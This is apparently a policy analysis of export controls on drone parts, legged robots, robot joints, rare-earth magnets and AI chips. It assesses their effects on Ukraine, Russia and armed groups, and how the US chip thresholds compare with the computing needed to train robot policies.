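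At 20 km per drone, 528,000 km of fibre would be enough for about 26,000 drones if none were used in telephone or internet networks. The same kind of fibre connects homes to the internet, and China makes hundreds of millions of kilometres a year, so a control on fibre would fail the separability test badly. Fibre also weakens the existing controls on drone radios, because a drone controlled through a cable does not need a radio link to its pilot.

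China's new rules could make some of these supplies harder to get. DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) reports that Beijing announced them on 19 October, so Russian buyers had a month to bring orders forward before the rules took effect. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner sees an opportunity for Kyiv. But Chinese officials can still approve any shipment, as the title of Vivdych's *Licensed, not banned* (2026) indicates.

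By early December the rules had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to affect Russia's drone launches, because the drones being launched contained parts that Russia had bought months earlier. Rising engine prices in Russia, or wreckage containing newer engines from a different manufacturer, would be better early evidence. The record of the Garpiya engine is a reason not to expect much effect, since China had already required licences for engines of that size for three years.

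### What would have happened without the controls?

The war would have caused much of Ukraine's move to local parts even without Chinese restrictions. In 2023, Ukraine removed taxes on imported drone parts, set up grants for drone developers, and made more drones than it imported. Imports of complete drones fell sharply in mid-2024, before China's September rules. Motor-G started mass production in December 2024 after a year and a half of development, so it must have begun work around the time China announced its first wartime controls on parts, more than a year before the next round.

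Ukrainian drone makers also had a strong military reason to buy locally, which would have applied even if China had not restricted sales. They can change a domestic part within days when Russia starts jamming a new frequency, while a foreign supplier may take months.

The pattern across parts also suggests that the controls were not the main reason Ukraine localised production. Ukraine first localised the parts that were easiest to make. China has restricted certain infrared cameras since 2023, yet Ukrainian companies make only 14% of their army's thermal cameras. They make 85% of the frames, which were never a clear target of the Chinese rules.

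Virtually all of the Ukrainian part makers that Savchii and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 said they could produce more but lacked orders, because drone makers often preferred imported parts, mostly Chinese ones. This is even better evidence that Chinese motors and flight controllers were not really scarce, since the Ukrainian ones would otherwise have sold out. Ukraine's own tax rules were part of the problem, because drone makers could import a finished motor free of value-added tax and customs duty, while a Ukrainian motor maker paid both on its raw materials. According to an IRON co-founder quoted by Супрун, this often made the Ukrainian part 10–20% more expensive.

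The controls probably caused some of the delays and a good part of the price rises. They also made manufacturers afraid of a complete cut-off. In the institute's survey, 23 of the 30 firms planned to phase out Chinese components. According to Babenko, nearly 90% of Vyriy's components were Chinese three years ago, and 70–80% are Ukrainian today. Worry about Beijing very probably contributed to that change. If so, China has lost some of its leverage over Ukraine and gained little in return.

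The number of drones the controls prevented is much harder to estimate, because the survey counted firms that had delays, not the drones they failed to build. If shortages cut Ukraine's 2024 production by 5%, they prevented more than 100,000 drones, which would matter a great deal to the soldiers who went without. But output was growing so fast that a loss of that size would not be visible in the annual figures. A control meant to keep Ukraine below 50,000 FPV drones a month would clearly have failed, since Ukraine was making four times as many by 2025. China never announced such a goal. It says that it opposes the military use of civilian drones, which is too vague to test.

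The two sides also had very different access to the same suppliers. President Zelenskyy told Kullab that China was "slightly" on Russia's side, and that for such a large country "slightly" means a lot. The official rules applied to both armies, so any advantage for Russia came from how officials and factories treated individual orders, which the published lists don't show.

### Armed groups that buy their drones

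Armed groups are harder to cut off than Ukraine because they need far fewer drones, even though they have no drone industry to fall back on. The Islamic State, the Houthis in Yemen, Mexican cartels and the resistance in Myanmar are among the best-documented cases. Only in Myanmar is there good reason to think that a supplier's restriction changed what a group could fly.

The Islamic State used small commercial quadcopters to drop grenades on Iraqi soldiers during the battle for Mosul. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that at its peak in 2017 the group carried out 60 to 100 or more drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. It got its equipment through a small network of front companies and individual buyers. They placed orders that looked much like any other customer's with hobby suppliers in several countries, and had the goods sent to Turkey.

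In 2017 DJI changed its software to stop its drones from flying over parts of Iraq and Syria, although users could buy tools to disable such limits. The Islamic State's drone attacks declined later that year, but the group was also losing Mosul and Raqqa, and the American-led coalition was jamming its drones and bombing its workshops. DJI's change may have helped a little, but losing the cities where the group built and launched its drones very likely mattered more.

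**The Houthis** had Iran's support. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them in April 2015. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research found that their Qasef-1 attack drone was nearly identical to an Iranian model, and UN experts later found German and Chinese commercial engines in the group's longer-range drones. The range of Houthi drones increased greatly under the embargo. The Qasef-1 could fly roughly 150 km, while in July 2024 a Houthi drone flew well over 1,500 km and killed a man in Tel Aviv.

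Navies have intercepted some shipments, so the embargo has kept some equipment from the Houthis. But it could not do much more while Iran was willing to supply designs, parts and training. The commercial engines are the most promising part to control, because a long-range drone needs a fairly powerful engine and few hobbyists need one. But Iran can still buy the engines itself and send them to the Houthis.

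**Mexican cartels** have faced few restrictions on buying drones. They use ordinary camera drones and crop sprayers, which anyone can buy in Mexico or across the American border. Mexico's defence ministry recorded 5 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023, though part of the increase may reflect better recording. China introduced temporary export controls on some consumer drones in September 2023, but the cartels could still buy drones that shops already had in stock.

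An export control would struggle here because the cartels need so few drones. The 2023 figure works out at about 35 attacks a month. Even if the cartels lost a drone in every attack, a single farm-supply dealer or electronics shop might sell enough to replace them.

Myanmar's resistance groups needed many drones after the army seized power in 2021. They bought Chinese camera and farming drones, built others from imported parts, and dropped bombs from them. Drones played a large part in the offensive that began in October 2023, when an alliance of ethnic armies captured many army posts in the north, near the Chinese border. The army then bought large numbers of Chinese drones, along with better jammers.

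Much of the Myanmar rebels' supply of drones and parts came over the land border with China, so Beijing could restrict it, and it had reason to because it did not want Myanmar's army to collapse. After rebels took the city of Lashio in 2024, China closed border crossings and cut off trade to areas they held. In October 2025 the BBC reported that Chinese restrictions on dual-use exports had made it harder for resistance groups to get drones or parts, and that prices had risen steeply. The army avoided these problems because it could buy openly from Chinese companies.

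This is a much better result than other suppliers got elsewhere, but the restriction was not the only cause. The army was also jamming more of the rebels' drones and conscripting tens of thousands of soldiers, and China had pressed one of the strongest rebel groups into a ceasefire. The rebels would probably have lost ground even with a steady supply of drones, though perhaps more slowly.

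## Controlling legged robots, joints and magnets

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its new drone rules took effect, China announced export controls on legged robots, in force from 29 December. Chinese companies make more than 90% of the world's four-legged robots, so China can restrict supply in a way that no Wassenaar state can.

China's rules cover robot bodies, joints, software and know-how together. Its software controls apply to every type of legged robot, including those whose bodies can be exported freely, whereas Wassenaar's dual-use entries for robot software depend on whether the robot itself is listed.

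### What Announcement No. 63 covers

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's decision, *公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. A legged robot needs an export licence if it meets any of seven criteria. Four of the criteria have higher limits for robots with wheels on the ends of their legs.

| Criterion | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
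|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with battery at rated load, or 65 kg without battery | Same |
| Temperature | Works stably at 55°C or hotter, or at −30°C or colder | Same |
| Communications | Has a radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Longest jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Highest climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

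Two of these criteria are unclear. The 80 kg limit applies to the total weight "at rated load", which may include the load itself. If it does, a 60 kg robot rated to carry 40 kg is over the limit. The communications criterion uses a Chinese word, 电台, that normally means a dedicated radio set. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, translates the criterion as "radio or satellite links", which could include Wi-Fi. The narrower meaning is much more likely, because nearly every legged robot has Wi-Fi and the broader meaning would make the other six criteria pointless.

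The controls on robot bodies exclude robots with one or two legs, unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. They cover a legged robot that can be separated into controlled machines. A company therefore can't avoid the controls by shipping a large robot dog as two walking halves, but it can export an ordinary humanoid without a licence for the body.

Under the entry for integrated joints, a joint needs a licence only if its maker specially designed it for a controlled robot and it exceeds both a maximum torque of 200 newton-metres (N·m) and a torque density of 100 N·m per kilogram. Some Chinese coverage, including 科创板日报's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026), wrongly reported that exceeding either limit is enough, which would have covered many small, light joints.

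The four software entries cover robot operating systems, virtual simulation systems, platforms that coordinate robots with local computers and cloud servers, and systems for collecting data and training models. The ten technology entries cover know-how for:

- designing robot arms;
- dexterous hands;
- smart flexible joints;
- sensors that combine several kinds of measurement;
- merging the data from such sensors;
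- controlling movement and tasks;
- deciding which task to do;
- interaction between people and robots;
- positioning and navigation;
- groups of robots working together.

Software and know-how need a licence only if they are specially designed for legged robots. A simulator written for all kinds of robots may fall outside the entry. The only research exemption is for movement and task control used in basic research. A Chinese laboratory can rely on it to share work on walking, but not on hands or navigation. The effect of these entries depends on how easily software and data cross borders, which later sections discuss.

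### Four robots against the criteria

The figures below come from the robots' makers. Unitree makes the Go2, B2 and G1. DEEP Robotics, a Hangzhou company that mainly sells inspection robots, makes the Lynx M20.

| Robot | Makers' figures | Licence for the body? |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, a small robot dog | About 15 kg, up to 13 km/h, climbs about 16 cm | Probably not |
| B2, a large robot dog | About 60 kg, over 21 km/h, over 20 km unloaded, jumps over 1.6 m | Yes, on speed, range and jump |
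| Lynx M20, wheel-legged | About 33 kg, works at up to 55°C, climbs 80 cm | Yes, on temperature and climb |
| G1, a light humanoid | About 35 kg, 7 km/h, two legs | No |

Chinese analysts have reached similar conclusions about the large robot dog. 吕 (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, judges from published figures that the rules probably cover the B2, and reports that Morgan Stanley expects the same of the A2, a lighter industrial model. The final decision will depend on each robot's configuration and the officials who examine it.

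The Lynx meets two of the limits exactly, at 55°C and 80 cm. Its maker could fall below both by publishing slightly more cautious ratings, as drone makers can with wind ratings. China addresses this with the same declaration rule that its drone controls use for products just short of the limits.

The Go2 is hard to classify because Unitree does not publish its maximum jump length, and the distance a robot can jump depends heavily on its trained policy. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), Ziwen Zhuang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it on Unitree's A1, an older robot dog of about 12 kg. It climbed 40 cm obstacles and leapt 60 cm gaps. Both figures meet the new Chinese limits, although the A1 weighs less than a fifth of the weight limit and Unitree sold it with much less capable walking software.

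China has not said whether officials will assess a robot running the software it ships with or the best software written for it. If they use the shipped software, a buyer can import an exempt robot and then install software that makes it more agile. If they use the best software, a new research paper could suddenly subject thousands of existing robots to export controls. Weight is a much firmer criterion because new software doesn't change it.

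### What armies have done with legged robots

Armies have tested and displayed legged robots far more than they have fought with them. At an arms fair near Moscow in August 2022, a Russian company exhibited a small robot dog with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. The robot, covered in black cloth, was apparently a Unitree model. A year later US Marines mounted a light rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1 at a training base in California. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a larger robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia, and that autumn the US Army took a robot dog with a rifle turret to Saudi Arabia to test it against drones.

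Armies at war have mostly used legged robots for scouting. Israeli forces have sent American-made robot dogs into buildings and tunnels in Gaza. In 2024 a Ukrainian brigade showed small robot dogs that it used to look into trenches and ruins, and observers identified them as modified Unitree Go2s.

China's own forces have gone further in developing purpose-built machines. They displayed "robot wolves", four-legged robots of about 70 kg, at a parade in September 2025. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) describes more recent footage of an apparently humanoid robot from Norinco, a state-backed arms company, crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge alongside robot wolves. The report it relies on gave no production figure and no indication of whether the robot could act without an operator. Legged robots have also appeared with soldiers in Haiti, according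 to the same article.

Chinese arms companies also take part in civilian robot planning. Jamestown Foundation's *New military civil fusion body for PRC robotics ecosystem* identifies a member of a Chinese robotics committee who works for CETC, a state company that supplies the armed forces with electronic warfare and command systems. This is good evidence that the defence industry is interested in robots, but it doesn't show much about how many robots soldiers have.

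Four-legged robots are still few compared with the drones used in war. According to the market researcher Counterpoint, cited in 易 (2026), *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, companies shipped about 46,000 of these robots worldwide in 2025 for all purposes. Ukraine alone was projected to make about a hundred times as many drones that year.

There are good reasons for the gap. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and can hit a target 20 km away within minutes. Even the cheapest robot dogs cost well over a thousand dollars and would take more than an hour to cover the same distance, and their batteries might not last that long. Ukraine relies on ground robots with wheels or tracks to carry ammunition and wounded soldiers. These are simpler than legged robots, carry more and fall outside the new Chinese rules. Legs are most useful on stairs, in rubble and in tunnels.

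An army that lost access to legged robots today would lose a convenient way to look inside buildings and some capacity for bomb disposal and carrying loads, but little firepower. This could change if legged robots become reliable enough to clear buildings without soldiers, and a control adopted now would already be in place by then.

The weight, range and speed criteria cover large robots, and a robot has to be fairly large to hold a rifle steady or carry a heavy explosive charge or a bomb-disposal arm. But a scouting robot needs little more than a camera and the ability to climb stairs, and an ordinary stair is about 18 cm high, well below the 30 cm limit. The robots that soldiers have most often adapted from commercial models are small, and Chinese companies could probably still export them without a licence.

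### Security or industry?

Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson justified the controls by saying that armies could use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The spokesperson described the controls as normal international practice and part of China's non-proliferation duties, and said that China had given advance notice to governments with which it holds regular export-control talks and would approve applications that met the requirements.

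In Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), China technology analyst Rui Ma says that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries. The controls' criteria partly support this view. Satellite links and operation at −30°C are more useful to soldiers than to a university, although mines and power companies want them too.

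科创板日报, a Shanghai business paper, puts more weight on industry, describing the controls' purpose as preventing the disorderly spread of high-end technology while protecting normal civilian trade. The exclusion for humanoids is the best evidence for an industrial motive. China's industry ministry expects the country's companies to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, and those companies can still sell the finished machines abroad. But they need a licence to export the know-how for hands, joints and movement that a foreign competitor would want most.

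The Associated Press says that the exclusion reflects the limited military potential of humanoids. That may be true of today's models, but it does not explain why China controls the know-how for building them. Bomb disposal partly explains this, because a robot dog that handles explosives needs an arm and some kind of hand, but it doesn't explain the controls on model-training systems for every legged robot, however small. Not all governments regard finished humanoids as harmless. In July 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying them from China and other adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC adds foreign produced robotics power inverters to Covered List* (2026).

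Retaliation is a third possible motive. China acted four months after the United States closed its market to new foreign robot models. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that since 2020 China has used export controls to respond to other governments, mainly that of the United States. But the new rules apply to every destination, and a measure aimed mainly at the United States could have singled out American buyers, as China's August drone measure did.

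Security and industrial motives probably both contributed, and the licensing decisions will be better evidence of their relative weight than the text is. If China readily approves exports of robot dogs to foreign power stations but refuses exports of joint designs to foreign robot makers, the industrial explanation will look much stronger. According to guidance from Beijing's city authorities, the ministry should normally decide within 45 working days of accepting an application, so the first decisions may not come until March 2027.

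Unitree's shares fell 8% on the day after the announcement. According to 翟 (2026), *部分腿式机器人实施出口管制，宇树科技*, the company told a reporter that it was still assessing the effect and would disclose any significant impact it found. UBTech, which mainly makes humanoids, said it expected no direct effect on its business or products.

The fall in Unitree's shares looks large compared with the revenue that depends on the new licences for robot bodies. Foreign sales brought in 43.65% of the company's main revenue in 2025, but 易 reports that more than 70% of the robot dogs it shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and education. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs will bring in about 10% of Unitree's 2026 revenue, including sales within China. If the share of these sold abroad is the same as for Unitree's other products, only about 4% of its revenue depends on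 the new licences.

DEEP Robotics is more exposed. In 2025 it sold 681 of its X-series robot dogs at an average of 287,500 yuan (about $40,000), which made up more than half its revenue. Its foreign sales were growing quickly from a small base. A power company that orders a few inspection robots for a particular project may not want to wait nine weeks for a decision, and will also worry about spare parts. Boston Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics could win some of these customers. Chinese industry would then lose sales with no military benefit, since the customers would still get robot dogs.

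### What makes a strong joint

Requiring export licences for joints could restrict robot building abroad more effectively than requiring them for finished robots, but only if foreign companies cannot make good enough joints themselves. Whether they can depends on torque, weight, gearing and magnets.

Torque is turning force. One newton-metre is the effect of pushing with a force of one newton at the end of a lever one metre long. Suppose a 60 kg robot dog carries a 40 kg load and trots with two feet on the ground at a time. Each of those legs supports about 490 newtons. If the foot is 0.2 metres in front of or behind the knee, the knee needs:

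490 N × 0.2 m = 98 N·m

Landing from a jump might triple this torque to 294 N·m. For an unloaded 15 kg robot dog with a foot 0.1 metres from the knee, the same calculation gives about 7 N·m when trotting and 22 N·m when landing. China's limit of 200 N·m therefore separates the joints of large robot dogs from those of small ones fairly well.

Torque density is a joint's maximum torque divided by its mass. A 2 kg joint that produces 240 N·m has a torque density of 120 N·m/kg, which is over the Chinese limit. A 3 kg joint with the same torque has a density of 80 N·m/kg and needs no licence. A robot has to carry its own joints, so a robot dog with twelve of the heavier joints, which weigh 12 kg more in total than the lighter ones, loses about that much payload or battery. This would matter a lot to a company competing on performance, but it might not matter to an army that only needs the robot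 to carry a camera up stairs.

The
 phrase "specially designed" weakens the entry for joints. Unitree advertises a knee joint for its H1 humanoid with a maximum torque of 360 N·m and a torque density of 189 N·m/kg, so it weighs about 1.9 kg. The joint easily exceeds both limits, but the H1 is not a controlled robot because it has two legs, so the entry does not cover a joint specially designed for it. The B2 robot dog, which the rules do cover, has joints with the same maximum torque. If a maker designs one joint for both kinds of robot, officials will have to decide whether it needs a licence when a customer orders it on its own.

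A joint's maximum torque also depends on the software that limits the current to its motor. More current produces more torque, until the motor overheats or the gears break. A workable test has to specify how long the joint must sustain the torque and whether the software limit counts, but the announcement specifies neither.

**Gear reducers** turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A 10:1 reducer cuts the speed to a tenth and, after friction losses, multiplies the torque by almost ten. High ratios have a drawback for walking because the motor's inertia, as felt at the foot, grows with the square of the ratio. It is 100 times larger at 10:1 than without gears, and 10,000 times larger at 100:1. This makes a leg with a very high ratio stiff when it hits the ground, and the shock can damage the gears.

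Robot dogs therefore mostly use low-ratio planetary gears, in which several small gears circle a central one. Many manufacturers can make these. Arms and humanoid upper bodies often use strain-wave gears, which bend a thin metal cup to reach ratios of 50:1 or more with almost no play. Strain-wave gears are harder to make well. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated the market, and Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive now compete with it.

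**Roller screws** turn rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers sit around a threaded shaft and spread the load over many points of contact, so a small screw can push very hard. Some humanoids use them to move their legs. The threads need precise grinding, which Swiss and German manufacturers are well known for.

China's joint entry probably does not cover such a linear actuator when its maker sells it separately. The entry's limit is on torque, whereas a screw produces a linear force, which becomes torque only when the screw acts on a leg. A screw that pushes with 8,000 newtons on a 5 cm lever produces 400 N·m, twice the limit. This gap matters little for robot dogs, which rarely use roller screws, and it is consistent with China's decision not to control finished humanoids.

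### Who can replace a joint, and how fast

Cheung (2025), in *Sunny Cheung Testimony*, told a US congressional commission in February 2025 that China's robot industry depended on foreign high-end actuators, and recommended American export controls on them. Less than two years later, China was itself restricting robot joints.

Cheung's description may once have been accurate for the most precise parts, and may still be for some. But *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that the country is rapidly shifting its robot hardware supply chain to domestic suppliers, helped by its electric-car and industrial-robot industries. Factories that make motors and gears for cars can adapt to making robot joints. Chinese firms have also undercut foreign competitors on actuators and screws, two of the most expensive parts of a robot, according to the newsletter *This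 Week in Robotic Learning #11*. An American licence requirement would now mostly hurt the American suppliers that compete with these firms.

KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts* reports that American manufacturers and researchers rely heavily on Chinese robot hardware. If Beijing blocked exports of high-torque joints to them, they would need to find or build another supply.

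How long that takes depends on the joint, and for small robots it may take only months. In 2018 the MIT researcher Benjamin Katz published the design of a joint for a 9 kg robot dog. The joint used a hobby aircraft motor and a simple planetary gear. It produced about 17 N·m of torque and weighed about half a kilogram, which gives a torque density of roughly 35 N·m/kg. That is a third of China's limit, but it was enough for the robot to do backflips. Any competent workshop could copy such a joint in small numbers.

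Joints above 200 N·m are harder to make because the gears must survive repeated shocks and the motor must shed more heat. Companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea already make them, but in smaller numbers and at higher prices. They would probably need one to three years to expand production, since Ukraine's Motor-G took a year and a half to bring much simpler drone motors into mass production. During that time, an army could buy enough joints for a few hundred large robot dogs from existing factories, but a company hoping to sell 50,000 humanoids would face a serious shortage. This again suggests that joint controls put more pressure on industry than on armies.

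Motors are difficult to produce in large numbers. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the think tank RUSI based on interviews with 18 people who design, make or use small drones, finds that a dedicated hobbyist can build a drone motor by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty is "a manufacturing at scale problem". Making 10,000 motors that all perform alike, at a competitive price, requires automation and testing that Chinese factories have spent 30 years improving.

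### Magnets

Nearly every good drone motor and robot joint contains permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. These magnets produce a strong magnetic field for their weight, so a motor of a given size can produce more torque. Ferrite magnets are cheap and widely available but far weaker, so a motor that uses them has to be bigger and heavier. Many neodymium magnets also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, which keeps them from losing strength when the motor gets hot.

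China's position is stronger in neodymium than in any finished part. Tollast puts its share of neodymium production at around 90%. *This Week in Robotic Learning #11* gives the same figure for refining, but only 60% for mining. Opening mines elsewhere does not help much if the ore still has to go to China for refining.

In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing some of them, including dysprosium and terbium. Neodymium was not on the list, but the rule covered many high-temperature neodymium magnets. By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford and other carmakers briefly stopped some production. Elon Musk said the licences were delaying Tesla's humanoid robot and Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military use. Exports recovered by late summer after talks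 between the two governments.

In October 2025, China announced a much broader rule. Some products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and China would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. The rule resembled the American rules on foreign goods with American content, but its threshold was far lower. In November, China suspended the rule for a year, before its provisions on foreign-made products took effect.

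The magnet controls caused serious disruption within two months, which the drone-part controls never did in Ukraine. Developing a new source of magnets also takes much longer than building a motor factory. The American company MP Materials restarted a rare-earth mine in California in 2018 but did not begin trial production of car magnets until January 2025. Japan has worked to reduce its dependence on China since 2010, when China cut off rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60% of its supply there.

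Small drones need little magnet material, which weakens the case above for controlling magnets rather than joints. If each of an FPV drone's four motors contains 10 grams of magnets, a fairly generous assumption, a drone needs 40 grams and Ukraine's 4.5 million drones need 180 tonnes. That is 9% of the 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets that Tollast reports Europe was expected to make in 2025.

The effect on a drone's price is modest too. One of Tollast's interviewees estimated that non-Chinese magnets would cost ten times as much. If 40 grams of Chinese magnets cost $4, the alternative costs $40, which raises the price of a $500 drone to $536. An army would readily pay the extra 7%. Carmakers, which need a kilogram or more per vehicle, and humanoid makers, which need several kilograms per robot, are much more sensitive to the price.

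Tollast's interviewees are less optimistic. Some of them, including a representative of a magnet company, expect shortages and high prices outside China, with no quick solution. Europe's first magnets are going to the car industry, and drone motors need small, thin magnets in particular shapes that a plant set up for cars may not make. A government could overcome both obstacles by ordering factories to serve drone makers first and by stockpiling magnets. A year's supply for 4.5 million drones would fit in a small warehouse. The shortage would do the most damage to a country that had done neither by the time a war began.

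Military magnets are also hard to separate from civilian ones. Cars, wind turbines, loudspeakers and hard drives all use magnets, and a magnet for a drone motor looks much like one for a power tool. China's magnet controls halted production at car factories before anyone could show that they had kept a weapon from being built. Governments outside China do not have the refineries to impose this kind of control, so they can only prepare for one.

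Another weakness of the 2025 controls as a military measure was that they covered magnets but not ordinary finished motors. A foreign company that could not get magnets could still buy Chinese motors containing them. The drone rules of November 2026 leave the same gap, since typical FPV motors fall well below the rules' limits. Restricting magnets but not motors encourages buyers to have their motors made in China, which benefits Chinese factories and does little to keep drones from an army.

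Tollast reports that China has been limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to permanent magnets. Ukrainian drone makers can get round this by buying complete Chinese motors through intermediaries, but Motor-G still has to find magnets for the motors it winds itself.

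## Controlling the chips that train and run robots

A robot with a trained policy depends on chips at two stages. Its developers train the policy on chips in a data centre or workstation, and a small computer inside the robot then runs it. The US government designed its chip limits for the largest AI models, and robots need far less computing at both stages. This weakens chip controls as a way to restrict military robots, even though the United States and its allies have a much stronger position in chips than in motors or magnets.

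### Estimating the computing behind a robot policy

Developers measure the size of a training run by its number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An outsider can estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption.

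OpenVLA, an open model that Stanford researchers and others released in 2024, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The team trained it for 14 days on 64 A100 chips from NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the estimate is:

64 × 1,209,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 10²² operations

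In January 2025 the US government set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, above which unpublished model weights would need an export licence. Training OpenVLA took a ten-thousandth of that. The table gives the same estimate for other robot models, based on the hardware their developers reported.

| Model | Reported training | Estimated operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy for a four-legged robot (2021) | One workstation chip, 20 minutes | Under 10¹⁷ | Over a billion times |
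| OpenVLA (2024) | 64 A100s, 14 days | 10²² | 10,000 times |
| GR00T N1, for humanoids (2025) | About 50,000 hours on H100s | 7 × 10²² | 1,400 times |
| Cosmos world models (2025) | 10,000 H100s, three months | Up to 3 × 10²⁵ | About 3 times |

The estimate for OpenVLA leaves out the training of Llama 2, the Meta language model that OpenVLA started from. Training the smallest version of Llama 2 took roughly 8 × 10²² operations, about eight times as many as the robot training. But anyone can download Llama 2, so a robot developer does not have to repeat that training.

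The Cosmos models are the exception in the table. They are world models, which predict video of what will happen next, and robot developers can use them to generate training data. Training one from scratch takes the kind of data centre that chip controls target, but NVIDIA has published the weights, so a developer who cannot get the chips can still use the models.

### How the US rule scores a chip

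Under entry 3A090 in the eCFR, a chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

The main limit is a score of 4,800. A data-centre chip with a lower score can also need a licence if it scores at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Some chips with lower densities fall into a second tier, which requires licences for fewer countries.

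The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in the National Law Review). The 2022 rule had instead combined the score with a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling chips to China that had slower connections but nearly the same computing speed.

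Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the 2023 rule also introduced an exemption for consumer applications. This exemption, the most important one for robots, excludes a chip from the entry if it scores below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, whatever its performance density.

### What data-centre controls can reach

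An H100 scores about 15,800, so exporting it to China requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has become more willing to grant one. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case approval of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, which has the same score as the H100 but more memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that chip for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen remote users.

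Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Gupta and colleagues cite a report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under US sanctions, used A100 chips through a cloud provider.

On 19 November 2026 the US government closed part of this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives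 the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000 across data centres that work as one.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The 64 A100s used to train OpenVLA have a combined score of about 320,000, less than 3% of the threshold. A Chinese company could train GR00T N1 in 33 days on 64 rented H100s, which together reach about 8% of the threshold.

The threshold makes more sense for large language models. A customer just below it, at 40% utilisation, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. In a month, though, it could perform about 8 × 10²³, enough to train GR00T N1 ten times. BIS would have to lower the threshold more than tenfold to affect robot policies of this size, and it would then be reviewing the computing needs of many ordinary businesses.

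Robot policies are likely to grow. If one needed a hundred times as much computing as GR00T N1, a customer just below the threshold would take about nine months to train it, so the rule would start to cause a real delay. It is hard to imagine a useful limit for walking policies, because a developer can train one on a gaming computer.

### Jetson Thor against the limit

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer module for humanoids and other advanced robots, is about the size of a paperback. The reseller Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* lists a kit containing one at $5,429. Shops advertise a speed of 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which would give a score of 8,280, but that speed applies to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many multiplications by zero. The rule counts only "dense" calculations, which skip none.

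NVIDIA (2026) gives the dense speed of the top module, the T5000, as 1,035 trillion operations at 4 bits and 517 trillion at 8 bits:

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

517 × 8 = 4,136

Both scores are about 14% below the limit. The cheaper T4000 scores 2,400 at either bit length.

The rule adds up all the processing units on a chip, so the T5000's full score is somewhat higher. Its general-purpose graphics cores perform about 8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which adds 258 points if they count separately from the AI cores. A small vision processor adds about 46 more, based on the data sheet's figures, for a total of around 4,440. The central processor also adds a little, but probably not the roughly 360 points needed to reach the limit.

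The T5000 falls outside the entry only because it is not a data-centre product. With a score of 4,140, it would exceed the density limit if its chip were smaller than about 700 square millimetres, and very few chips are larger. If NVIDIA marketed the same chip for data centres, the company would almost certainly need a licence to export it.

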